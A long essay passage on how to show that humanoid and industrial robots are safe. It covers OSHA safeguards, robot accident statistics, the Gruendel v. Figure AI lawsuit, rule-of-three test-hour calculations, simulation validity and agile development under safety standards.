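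Field evaluation suits fail-fast developers fairly well, because they can put two robots into a pilot without certifying a whole product line. But the label covers the machine only as the engineer inspected it, and a new battery or motor drive may require another inspection. The engineer also looks mainly for risks of shock and fire, so a humanoid that passes could still fall on someone.

### Japan's test zones

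In November 2003, Japan's government approved a special zone (*tokku*) for robot testing in Fukuoka Prefecture, and zones in Osaka, Gifu, Kanagawa and Tsukuba followed. Between 2004 and 2007, a laboratory at Waseda University tested two-legged robots on public roads in the Fukuoka zone. *Intersection of "Tokku" Special Zone, Robots, and the Law* (2015), by Yueh-Hsuan Weng and colleagues, describes the system and calls the Waseda tests the first of their kind in the world.

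A zone relaxes particular rules, such as those on using a road for experiments, within a limited area, but it does not certify the robot. A local authority proposes an exemption, and the national government approves it and later reviews the results. If the exemption has caused no trouble, the government can extend it to the whole country. This is close to applying fail fast to regulation, since the small area limits the damage if the exemption is a mistake.

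### Fences, slow speeds and switches

The usual protections for people near an unproven robot are decades old, and engineers developed them for fixed arms.

The most effective safeguard is to keep people out. OSHA's *Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987), which the agency has since archived, describes a fence with an interlocked gate. Opening the gate stops the robot and the machinery around it. To restart them, someone has to close the gate and then operate a control outside the fence, so the robot does not start moving if the gate swings shut behind a technician.

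People who teach a robot a movement, or find out why it keeps dropping boxes, often need to be inside the fence with the power on, where the fence can't protect them. Industrial robots therefore have a manual mode that limits their speed to 250 millimetres per second, about a fifth of walking pace. If the programmer takes half a second to react, the arm travels about 12 centimetres before it begins to stop, compared with a metre if it were moving at two metres per second.

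The limit is also slightly below 0.28 metres per second, the speed the contact formula allows for even a very heavy robot if the person is free to move. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, recommends an even lower speed where the arm could crush or shear something.

In manual mode, the programmer also holds a three-position enabling switch, often built into the handheld control unit. The robot moves only while the programmer keeps the switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either. DGUV wants a safety-rated control system to monitor the speed limit, but points out that ISO 10218-1 has also permitted robots without such monitoring, which leaves the programmer to stop the robot if it moves too fast.

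The emergency stop is a last resort that only works if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time. In 1987, OSHA called for one in every zone where someone might need it and another on the handheld unit, each overriding every other control. An emergency stop may also leave energy stored in the machine. In one accident that OSHA describes, an operator troubleshooting a metal-plating robot set off the emergency stop, which delayed the release of air from a pressurised store. When the operator activated the return mode, the arm jumped and jammed the operator's thumb against the structure. OSHA also warned that cutting all power could drop a robot's arm or fling its load, so engineers already knew of a milder form of the humanoid's stopping problem then.

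These measures work badly for walking robots. A biped that starts to tip has to swing a leg out quickly to catch itself, and if its legs could move at only 250 millimetres per second, it would probably fall. Slow tests also don't reliably show how a learned policy behaves at full speed, because momentum changes the task, so someone eventually has to run the robot at full speed. OSHA's glossary defines "attended program verification" as the period when a person inside the robot's space checks its tasks at their programmed speed. But a team trying out a newly trained policy would do better to stand behind a screen and hang the robot from an overhead gantry that catches it if it falls.

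### Accidents during setup and repair

OSHA wrote in 1987 that many robot accidents happen during programming, adjustment, testing, cleaning, inspection and repair rather than during normal operation. It based this on then-recent studies from Sweden and Japan. OSHA's current manual repeats the finding, and *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) cites the manual for it. All three documents probably rest on the same few studies, which are now about forty years old, and OSHA gives no counts from them.

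Only one of the ten accidents that OSHA listed in 1987 happened during programming, when an arm moved erratically and struck the operator. In most of the others, someone was retrieving a part, adjusting something or making a repair while the robot had power, or while a colleague could accidentally switch it on.

Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the national register of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths involving robots over 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. The descriptions of 24 deaths mentioned maintenance. Layne could identify the kind of maintenance in 17 of these, and in 12 of those the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These are small jobs, and someone might do them without locking off the power because the robot has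 only stopped for a moment.

The figures are lower bounds, because the search found only deaths whose short description included words such as "robot". EHS Today reported an earlier NIOSH count of at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more over a shorter period. Different definitions may explain much of the gap, since Layne notes that there is no unambiguous definition of a robot. Maintenance appeared in 8 of the 19 descriptions up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that, but the later descriptions were more detailed, so the rise may not be real.

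A bigger problem is that Layne had no data on how many hours people spent near robots in each kind of work. If maintenance made up 5 per cent of those hours, and the other 17 deaths all happened during normal operation, then an hour of maintenance was about 27 times as deadly as an hour of normal operation. If maintenance made up half the hours, it was only 1.4 times as deadly. The 5 per cent figure seems much nearer the truth for a fenced factory robot, but it is still a guess.

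The newest large study, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,076 claims, the largest collection of robot injuries so far. About 85 per cent were for medical care only, with at most a week off work. The robot had power in 48.5 per cent of the cases and no power in 18.8 per cent, and the reviewers could not tell in the rest. The study does not separate programming, testing or maintenance from normal running, so it does not settle who may stand near an uncertified robot.

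The study shows that many injuries around robots have little to do with a moving arm. About a fifth of the claims came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts. Falls, slips and trips made up about a tenth of the claims but nearly 30 per cent of the cost. The study also highlights people with little experience of the workplace. Of the 158 claims from the services sector, 114 came from temporary staffing agencies, and most of those workers were hurt in factories.

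In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues examined 77 cases of severe injury that employers reported to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. They recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities, and single out finger amputations as the injury to reduce after contact. A scanner that detects legs near the floor would not protect a hand inside a gripper.

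Almost all of this evidence concerns finished industrial robots, so it applies to prototypes only by analogy. Developers know their robot better than a factory crew knows its own, which should help, although OSHA describes overfamiliarity as the most common problem among the human errors it discusses. Developers also approach the robot far more often. A team that runs forty trials a day and steps in after each one to reset the robot would make forty entries, whereas a production cell might need a handful. A faster development cycle means more of the brief interventions that recur in the deaths Layne describes, unless the team can reset the robot from outside the fence or cuts its power at every entry.

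### Gruendel v. Figure AI

A lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, concerns how the company allegedly treated people near its prototypes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, claiming that Figure had fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired after warning*, reports that a funding round had valued the company at $39 billion two months before the lawsuit. The law firm DDG dates the dismissal to 2 September 2025 and says he is suing under California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report hazards.

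Figure rejects this account. AllMind's *Figure AI was sued by the former product safety director*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that the company says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will contest the suit. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* also quotes a spokesperson's rebuttal. The press coverage dates from the days after the filing, before any court had tested the complaint or Figure's public denial. The details of what happened inside the company come only from Gruendel's side.

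Gruendel says he ran impact tests on the company's Figure 02 robot. According to the complaint, as quoted by the news site Futurism, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and its impacts were "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". DDG's summary adds that the forces were far more than enough to fracture an adult skull.

If Gruendel's numbers are right, Figure could not rely on contact being gentle, and people needed to stay out of reach whenever the robot could move at full speed. The results alone would not show that Figure did anything wrong. Many industrial arms could break a skull, and factories use them behind fences. A safety engineer also ought to measure the force before anyone works beside a robot.

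The complaint describes a malfunctioning robot that struck a steel refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee. Ngo reports a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep, while some outlets reported three quarters. Either way, the employee was allegedly within reach of a robot hitting that hard, with neither a fence nor a low speed for protection. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, Kalil's post on a personal blog, lists further allegations that a robot nearly kicked someone in the head and that staff worked around the robots without barriers or training. I find these claims more worrying than the impact tests because they concern basic precautions that OSHA was already recommending in 1987.

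Gruendel also alleges that Figure abandoned its plan to certify the robot's emergency stop, although he had recommended in writing that it keep a certified one. Certification would have given the staff independent evidence that a stop command would reach the motors, and without that evidence they needed to stand farther from the robot. Even a certified button would probably not have prevented the damage to the refrigerator, because nobody can press it in the fraction of a second that an arm takes to swing.

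DDG lists two more complaints: that someone removed a safety feature for appearance without the safety team's approval, and that Figure had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses. Under ISO 12100, removing a safeguard requires a new risk assessment. The lack of a recording system would also be a failure by fail-fast standards, because a team can't learn much from near misses it doesn't record.

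Gruendel's remaining allegation concerns a safety roadmap that he says he showed investors in the summer of 2025. He says the plan contributed to their decision to invest, and that a senior engineer named Edelberg then gutted it. The protections for trials have little bearing on this allegation. Safety plans should change as a company learns more about its robot, but someone should record the reason for each change and accept the risk that remains. The parties dispute whether Figure had a good reason.

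Futurism also reports Figure's announcement that its Figure 02 robots had completed 11 months at a BMW plant in the US, where they supposedly helped produce over 30,000 cars. Even a perfect safety record there would not refute Gruendel, because a car plant may separate people from robots with barriers that an office lacks.

### Three metres from a walking robot

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot and Rethink Robotics, advises people to stay at least three metres away from any full-size walking robot. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight, and therefore also its kinetic energy at the same speed. So when a small humanoid topples harmlessly in a demonstration, that doesn't show that a large one would be safe. Bipeds also put a lot of energy into their legs when they are losing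 their balance, so their limbs may be moving fastest when the robot is hardest to predict. Brooks expects that nobody will certify humanoids to share space with people until someone builds a walking robot that is much safer to be near.

The energy of a fall increases even more steeply with size, because a taller robot also falls from higher up. The 60 kg humanoid modelled earlier as a toppling rod has its centre of mass at 0.85 metres, so falling releases about 60 × 9.8 × 0.85, or 500 joules. A half-size copy weighs 7.5 kg and releases about 31 joules, a sixteenth as much. The three-metre distance is a rule of thumb, but it isn't excessive, because the taller robot's head can land 1.7 metres from its feet, and a stumbling step and an outstretched arm could easily add another metre.

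The weak point in Brooks's argument for a three-metre distance is that it deals much more with how bad an accident would be than with how likely one is. A large factory arm can carry more energy than a falling humanoid, yet people work near such arms where a scanner and a safety controller can reliably stop them. Bipeds lack an equally reliable stop. If a humanoid could always kneel before anyone came within reach, most of the case for three metres would disappear. Agility is attempting something like this with Digit.

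Other makers try to reduce the energy of a fall. 1X's home humanoid, NEO, is about as tall as the robot in the example but weighs only about 30 kg, which halves the energy to roughly 250 joules. That is still about eight times the energy of the half-size robot's fall.

Keeping people three metres away also limits what developers can learn about how people behave around the robot, since nobody can hand it a box from that distance. A team could start at three metres and move people closer as falls become rarer. It would have to decide how many hours without a fall justify each move closer, and whether hours logged before the last change to the balance software still count.

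## How much testing would show that a robot is safe, and can simulation supply it?

A team can calculate how many failure-free hours of testing it needs from the highest rate of falls or injuries it will accept. For serious injuries, that usually means years of running the robot on the same software.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails dangerously at a steady average rate of *λ* times per hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is e^(−*λn*), which shrinks as the rate goes up. At the rate where a clean run has only a 5 per cent chance,

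e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*

If a robot runs for *n* hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 3/*n* per hour. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, the robot would have had a better than 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in that time. The rule also works for trials instead of hours if there are more than about thirty.

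The rule can also be rearranged to give the length of test that a target rate requires. The last column of the table is calculated for a fleet of 100 robots that each work 16 hours a day, a total of 1,600 hours a day.

| Target: dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 19 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5 years |
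| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 51 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,100 years |

At the weak end of performance level d, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFH) is one in a million. Engineers can't calculate the PFH of a learned balance controller from a parts list, so the safety argument would have to rely much more on testing.

Even a good robot could fail this test. If its true rate is one failure per million hours, it has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3 million hours without one, and a robot ten times better would still fail the test about one time in four. After one failure, the team needs about 4.7 million hours in total, and that figure applies only if the team leaves the fault unfixed, because a fix creates a new version to test.

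Fail-fast developers change the software long before five years are up. If they release a version every two weeks and restart the count each time, the fleet runs each version for 22,400 hours. With no dangerous failures, those hours support a claim of at most about 1.3 failures per 10,000 hours, some 130 times the target rate. A policy retrained every night gets 1,600 hours, which, again with no failures, support a claim of at most one dangerous failure per 530 hours. To collect 3 million hours within two weeks, the company would need more than 13,000 robots.

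An hour in which nobody approaches the warehouse arm adds almost nothing to the evidence that its scanner detects people, so it makes more sense to count approaches. A test rig can produce those quickly. At fifty approaches per eight-hour shift, 3 million hours contain about 19 million approaches. If a rig pushes a dummy into the scanner's field every ten seconds, 100 rigs running day and night could produce that many in 22 days.

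*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates when this kind of acceleration helps. It uses a target common in aviation, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, and assumes that each test input takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second in service would need 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a month would need 16 days. A protective stop is closer to the monthly case because it acts only occasionally. A biped's balance controller is closer to the ten-per-second case because it corrects the robot's posture many times a second while the robot is standing. Gravity also limits how quickly balance can be tested on a physical robot.

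The rig also has a weakness, because pushing one dummy along one path 19 million times mostly shows that the scanner can detect that dummy on that path.

### Figure's 30 homes

Measuring a robot's skill takes far fewer trials than showing that it is safe. In September 2026 Figure, which Gruendel is suing, published a report on a test of its humanoids in homes they had never entered. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for the test. 박 (2026) relays the details of Figure's report in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a post on a Korean programmers' forum.

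The robots put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, folded four towels and put them in a basket, and made a bed. Engineers had trained them on these three chores elsewhere, but collected no data in the test homes and kept one fixed version of the software for each chore. There was no partial credit. A trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* (2026) also reports.

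The robots completed 87 of 140 towel trials, 56 of 140 toy trials and 94 of 140 bed trials, or 237 of 420 in all. An otherwise identical version that skipped the initial training on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour completed 35 of 420. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) says the evaluation was blind. Figure ran the evaluation itself, though, and Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody has independently tested any of the company's home demonstrations.

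The 420 trials measure skill quite precisely. The success rate is 56.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of 4.7 percentage points either way. The gap between the two versions is about ten times that margin, so Figure learned beyond reasonable doubt that its first training stage works. The company itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

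If nobody was hurt in any of the 420 trials, the rule of three puts the upper bound on injuries at 3/420, or 0.7 per cent per trial. The data would therefore not rule out an injury about every seven weeks in a household that asked for three chores a day. To bring the bound down to one injury per million chores, Figure would have to repeat the experiment about 7,000 times without hurting anyone.

Even 0.7 per cent may be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If danger depends mostly on the home, for example on whether it has a steep staircase or a glass table, then Figure's sample is effectively 30 homes rather than 420 trials. With no dangerous incidents in 30 homes, up to about one home in ten could still be dangerous. The homes were also rented for the test, so presumably no toddlers were present.

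The most useful safety data from the experiment would be how often somebody had to intervene, and why. The success rate counts those trials as failures, along with the ones in which a towel missed the basket. That scoring makes sense for a team trying to improve the robot's skill, but a safety engineer would want the two kinds of failure listed separately.

### Why fixing faults doesn't shorten the test

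A fail-fast developer might object that the robot gets better with every fix, so it's unfair to judge the current version only by its own test hours. From the early 1970s, reliability researchers built "reliability growth models", which use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable a program will be after the latest repair.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why these models are useful only up to a point. They give test figures for a military-style command and control system that its programmers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

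This happens because testing finds the frequent faults first. The remaining faults show up rarely, so each one takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fleet of 100 robots would take 50 years, on average, to encounter one particular such fault. A fleet of 10,000 would encounter it about every six months, which is one reason a successful pilot is weak evidence about a mass-market product.

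Butler and Finelli tried the extrapolation on a small experimental program. Its probability of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have reached the aviation target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

These models also mostly assume that repairs work. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in one seems to be to run the program for a long time and see nothing go wrong. They put a number on what a clean run is worth to someone with no prior opinion. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of lasting another *t* hours is

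*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

So after any run without a failure, there is an even chance that the next failure comes within the same length of time again. For 95 per cent confidence that a coming period will be free of failures, the clean run has to be 19 times as long as that period. Two clean weeks of the 100-robot fleet would give that much confidence for about the next 1,180 robot-hours, which the fleet would complete before the end of the next day.

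Two detectors that each miss one person in a thousand will together miss only one in a million if they fail independently, but building them separately doesn't guarantee that they will. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. Two neural networks trained on similar pictures of people standing up may both miss a worker crouching behind a pallet.

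The best-known version of the argument is about cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. In the simplest case, described in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article about the report, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure again comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles.

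I think this literature is less discouraging for robot makers than its titles suggest. Butler and Finelli's impossibility result concerns "ultrareliability", which they define as fewer than one failure in 10 million hours. They class rates from there up to one in a thousand hours as moderate, and that range includes a robot with a target of one in a million. A hundred robots could supply the evidence in five years, but this is impractical because nobody will leave a robot's software unchanged for that long while competitors improve theirs.

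Regulators have mostly responded by requiring less reliability from software. Littlewood and Strigini report that Britain's nuclear guidelines at the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, a team can demonstrate that failure rate with 30,000 demands and no failures. Any further reduction in risk has to come from other protective equipment. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

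### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Peter Bishop, a safety consultant at the British firm Adelard, replied to the RAND report on a mailing list. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes rather than deaths. Crashes are much more common, so about a million miles would be enough to show that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human driver. A hundred cars could cover that in a year at 10,000 miles each. Bishop argues that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that stop most crashes from killing anyone.

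Robot makers can do the same by counting unplanned contacts, stumbles, and late stops. If one stumble in a thousand leads to a harmful fall, a team that counts stumbles learns roughly a thousand times as fast as one that counts harmful falls. This also suits fail-fast developers, because a stumble does little damage and they can study it the same day.

The weak point is the assumed ratio. It was reasonable to expect seat belts to work equally well in a driverless car, but a robot has nothing like a seat belt, and an update can change the ratio without anyone noticing. A new balance policy might halve the number of stumbles by taking faster, harder recovery steps, yet make the robot more dangerous because the remaining stumbles do more damage. Teams that count lesser events therefore also need to measure their severity after each update, for instance by the speed of the foot or the force of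 the contact.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Restarting the count at zero after every change is too strict when the change is small. If two versions differ only in the colour of a status light, the test hours from the old version are still nearly as informative as before. It is harder to say how much the old hours should count after a larger change.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to this with two colleagues in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (2020). Their approach is Bayesian, so it starts from the assessor's beliefs and updates them with evidence. It is also conservative, because the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend and the calculation makes the least favourable assumptions about everything else.

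In simplified form, the argument is that if the new version misses the target, either the old version missed it too or the new one is worse. The assessor's doubt about the new version is therefore at most the sum of the doubts about those two possibilities. Suppose 3 million clean hours have left an assessor 95 per cent sure that the old version meets the target, and the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the update made nothing worse. The doubts are 5 and 10 per cent, which total 15 per cent, so the assessor can be at least 85 per cent sure that the new version meets the target before it has run for an hour.

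The doubts add up. With 10 per cent doubt per update, ten updates leave no confidence. With 1 per cent, a year of fortnightly updates lowers confidence from 95 to 69 per cent. To stay above 90 per cent for the year, the team must keep its doubt about each update below 0.2 per cent.

A good track record won't justify that. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for the chance that the next attempt will succeed after *n* successes in *n* attempts. Someone with no prior opinion should put it at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After a year of 26 harmless updates, that is 27/28, which leaves a 3.6 per cent chance that the next update will be harmful. The team needs another reason for confidence, such as proof that the changed code cannot affect the part that matters for safety.

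Clean hours on the new version help as well, if the assessor believes something more specific beforehand. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the engineers have met a design goal of one failure in 10 million hours, ten times better than the target. The least favourable assumption about the other 10 per cent is that the robot only just misses the target, because then it would be hardest to catch. Call the design goal *ε*, the target *p* and the initial confidence *θ*. After *n* clean hours, confidence in meeting the target is at least

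*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)]

This reaches 95 per cent after about 830,000 hours, which would take the fleet 17 months instead of five years. An assessor who starts at 50 per cent needs 3.3 million hours, slightly more than the rule of three requires. To reach 95 per cent in a single two-week release, the assessor would have to start at 94.9 per cent, because two weeks of testing would add only a tenth of a percentage point.

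So these methods make it worthwhile to argue about what an update changed. The argument is fairly easy for conventional software, where engineers can trace which functions a change affects. It is much harder for a retrained neural network, because retraining adjusts millions of numbers at once and may change the robot's behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault the team meant to fix. An overnight retraining run usually meets none of Littlewood and Strigini's conditions for trusting gradual improvement, which were small changes, simple and well-understood interactions between the parts, and enough running time for each version to build up a record.

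### Three million hours by tomorrow morning

Simulation can accumulate test hours quickly. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes training the software that controls balance and movement entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. If each ran only as fast as real time, they would accumulate 3 million hours in 15 hours, so a team that retrained its robot could simulate the equivalent of five years of fleet testing in less than a day.

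Figure was using those environments to train the robot and did not present them as safety evidence. But the idea of using simulated hours as evidence is old. GlobalSpec reported at the time that RAND's report on cars suggested supplementing road testing with methods such as simulators, accelerated tests and pilot studies. *We know how to build smarter robots* (Kolhar, 2026) argues for using simulated evidence in robotics. Kolhar, a test engineer at Figure writing in a personal capacity, thinks that listing test cases one by one breaks down for robots that learn by trial and error, because they can behave in too many ways. Kolhar would rather run huge numbers of randomised simulations, search for conditions that make the robot fail, and specify formally what it must never do.

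The rule of three applies to simulated hours too, but it then bounds only the simulated robot's failure rate. The real robot can fail in ways that the simulator can reproduce and in ways that it can't. More computing power can bring the rate of the first kind of failure close to zero, but it doesn't reduce the rate of the second.

A team can estimate the second part by replaying real incidents. Suppose it recreates 30 incidents from its laboratory in the simulator and sees the same failure all 30 times. By the rule of three, up to about one incident in ten could still be of a kind that the simulator would miss. Even if the team then removed every fault it found in simulation, it could claim only a tenfold improvement in the robot. It would need 3,000 successful replays to claim a thousandfold improvement. A company whose robots fail often in the laboratory, and which keeps good records, can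 do this more easily than one whose robots rarely fail.

### How well do simulators predict real robots?

Recent studies that compare simulated and real results deal almost entirely with skill. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team (2025) used a video-generating model as the simulator. The model takes movement commands from the robot's software and generates the pictures that the robot's cameras would have recorded. The team checked the simulator's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot, covering eight versions of the software and five tasks. The simulator predicted well which versions would do better, including in scenes with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds.

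A fail-fast team mostly needs a simulator to rank versions correctly, so that it can discard the worse ones without testing them on a robot. A safety assessor needs the actual failure rate, which a simulator can get wrong even when its ranking is perfect, for example by making every version look ten times safer than it is.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela et al., 2025) estimates the actual success rate of a robot's software from many simulated runs and a smaller number of hardware runs, with matching objects and starting positions. The method measures the simulator's average error on the matched pairs and corrects the large simulated sample by that amount. It needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer hardware trials to get equally tight bounds on the success rate.

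That saving is modest because simulation must predict real outcomes very closely to replace most real trials. In the textbook version of the method, with unlimited simulation, the number of real trials needed is proportional to 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes on the same trial. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the real trials. Saving 99 out of 100 would require a correlation of 0.995, so the simulator would have to predict almost every individual success and failure.

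The method helps even less with rare injuries, because comparing outcomes can validate a simulator only for events that happen often enough to compare. If a team ran 420 matched pairs and nobody got hurt in either the real or the simulated trials, the simulator would look perfectly accurate. But the team still couldn't rule out an injury rate of 0.7 per cent, just as it couldn't from the real trials alone.

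### What would make a simulator credible?

A team can validate the simulated physics that leads to an injury without injuring a warehouse worker. For example, it can compare simulated stopping distances with measurements of real stops.

First the engineers check that the program solves its equations correctly. They might drop a simulated box and compare its speed with the textbook value, or halve the time step and see whether the results stay the same. Then they measure the real arm's friction, motor strength and delays, and adjust the model to match. After that they need measurements from stops that they did not use to adjust the model. If 59 randomly chosen stops all end within the simulated distance plus a fixed margin, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of stops will.

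That is far from one in a million, so the team also needs an argument from physics. Stopping distance increases with speed, load and reach, so if the model is accurate at the highest speed with the heaviest box and the arm fully extended, the easier cases should also be safe. No such argument exists for a camera network. It may detect workers in dim light and workers in grey jackets, yet miss a worker in a grey jacket in dim light. Simulation is therefore much easier to defend for mechanical questions than for perception.

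The file for an assessor should also state which software version and which conditions the validation covers, and how large the remaining errors are. European vehicle law already works roughly like this. Its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles let manufacturers use simulation but require them to show that their tools are credible, partly by comparing simulated results with physical tests.

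British regulators seem to want something similar from robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop in Manchester where six regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for workplace safety, nuclear power and civil aviation, discussed inspection robots. They described evidence that included simulation, physical tests and pilots, with tests in restricted settings before any wider use. They wanted a safety case to state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and wanted tests to show that the robot's AI and its safety system are independent. The report treats simulation as a supplement to physical testing and gives no rate for converting simulated hours into real ones.

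### What simulation finds and what it misses

Simulation is best at finding bad combinations of conditions the team already knows about. It can try every box weight at every arm speed with a person approaching from every direction, including cases that would be unethical to test with a real person. If the team runs the robot's real software on its real computer and simulates only the surroundings, simulation is also good at finding timing faults, such as a stop command that arrives late when the computer is busy.

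Random trials are a slow way to find rare accidents, so some researchers search for them directly. The University of York's *System-level verification*, guidance from a project at the Australian National University, criticises tests that drag a dummy along a fixed path, because a developer who knows the path can make the robot pass. The project's software instead starts with a safe path that a person might walk and looks for the nearest path that ends in a collision, called a "kamikaze" trajectory. If a small deviation can cause a collision, the robot is dangerous around ordinary people. The guidance proposes repeating the assessment after every major update, in a visit of 15 to 30 minutes. That would suit fail-fast developers, although the guidance says the method is still at an early stage.

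A team can also use a search like this to compare versions without estimating a failure rate. If the smallest deviation that leads to a collision drops from 40 centimetres to 10 after an update, the team has good reason to reject the update, even if it has run for many hours without a failure.

Simulation mainly misses things that nobody thought to include. The dented hose that brought down Atlas would not have burst in a simulator unless an engineer had modelled hoses, dents and the fall that caused the dent. The same goes for a loosening connector, a worn gripper pad, or glare from a wet floor. The missile designers who forgot that the crew might lower a fuelled missile would probably have left that possibility out of a simulation too.

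Simulation is also a less reliable test for robots that were trained in it. Kolhar recommends validating these robots with the same techniques that developers use to train them, such as varying friction and lighting at random. That is efficient, but if the simulator makes floors slightly too grippy, the robot will learn to depend on the extra grip and still pass a walking test in the same simulator. A separate simulator, built by other people and checked against different measurements, would catch some of these errors, and physical tests on a slippery floor would catch more.

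People are the hardest part to simulate. When the warehouse team's new policy swings the arm wider and faster, a decent simulator will show within minutes that the scanner now triggers the stop too late, so the team can reject the policy before trying it on the real arm. But the simulated workers lean in to free a jammed box only in ways someone has programmed or recorded. To find out what real workers do, the team has to watch them, which it can do with the arm's power off.

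## Can iterative software methods produce the evidence a certifier needs?

Teams that work in short cycles can produce the evidence a certifier needs, at least for conventional software. They have to write requirements and test records in every cycle, and someone other than the programmer has to check them. Early studies suggest that working this way can make projects faster and cheaper, but they don't measure accidents. Learned controllers fit this process less well, because nobody writes requirements for the individual parts of a neural network.

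### The V-model and agile work

Safety engineers usually draw a software project as a V. The left side runs down from the system requirements, through the software requirements and the design, to the code at the bottom. The right side runs up through the tests, with each level of testing opposite the step it checks. Unit tests check pieces of code against the detailed design, integration tests check that the pieces work together, and system tests check the finished system against its requirements.

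For the warehouse arm, the requirement at the top left might be that the arm stop before a walking person can reach it. Further down, engineers turn this into a half-second limit, and then into code that reads the scanner. If they do each step once and in order (the "waterfall" method), they may not discover that half a second is too long until they test the arm at the top right, and then they have to redo much of both sides.

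Agile teams go through the whole sequence many times in short cycles. In Scrum, the most widely used agile method, a team keeps a prioritised list of work called a *backlog*. It takes the top items into a *sprint*, a cycle of at most a month, and finishes by demonstrating working software and revising the list. Scrum therefore applies "fail fast" on a fixed schedule. But the manifesto that launched the agile movement in 2001 lists "working software over comprehensive documentation" among its values, which sounds like the opposite of what an assessor wants.

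### What the standards require

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets stricter objectives for software whose failure would have worse consequences. The strictest apply to level A, which covers software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. In *AC 20-115D*, the US Federal Aviation Administration tells developers to satisfy every objective for their software's level and to produce the data that demonstrates it.

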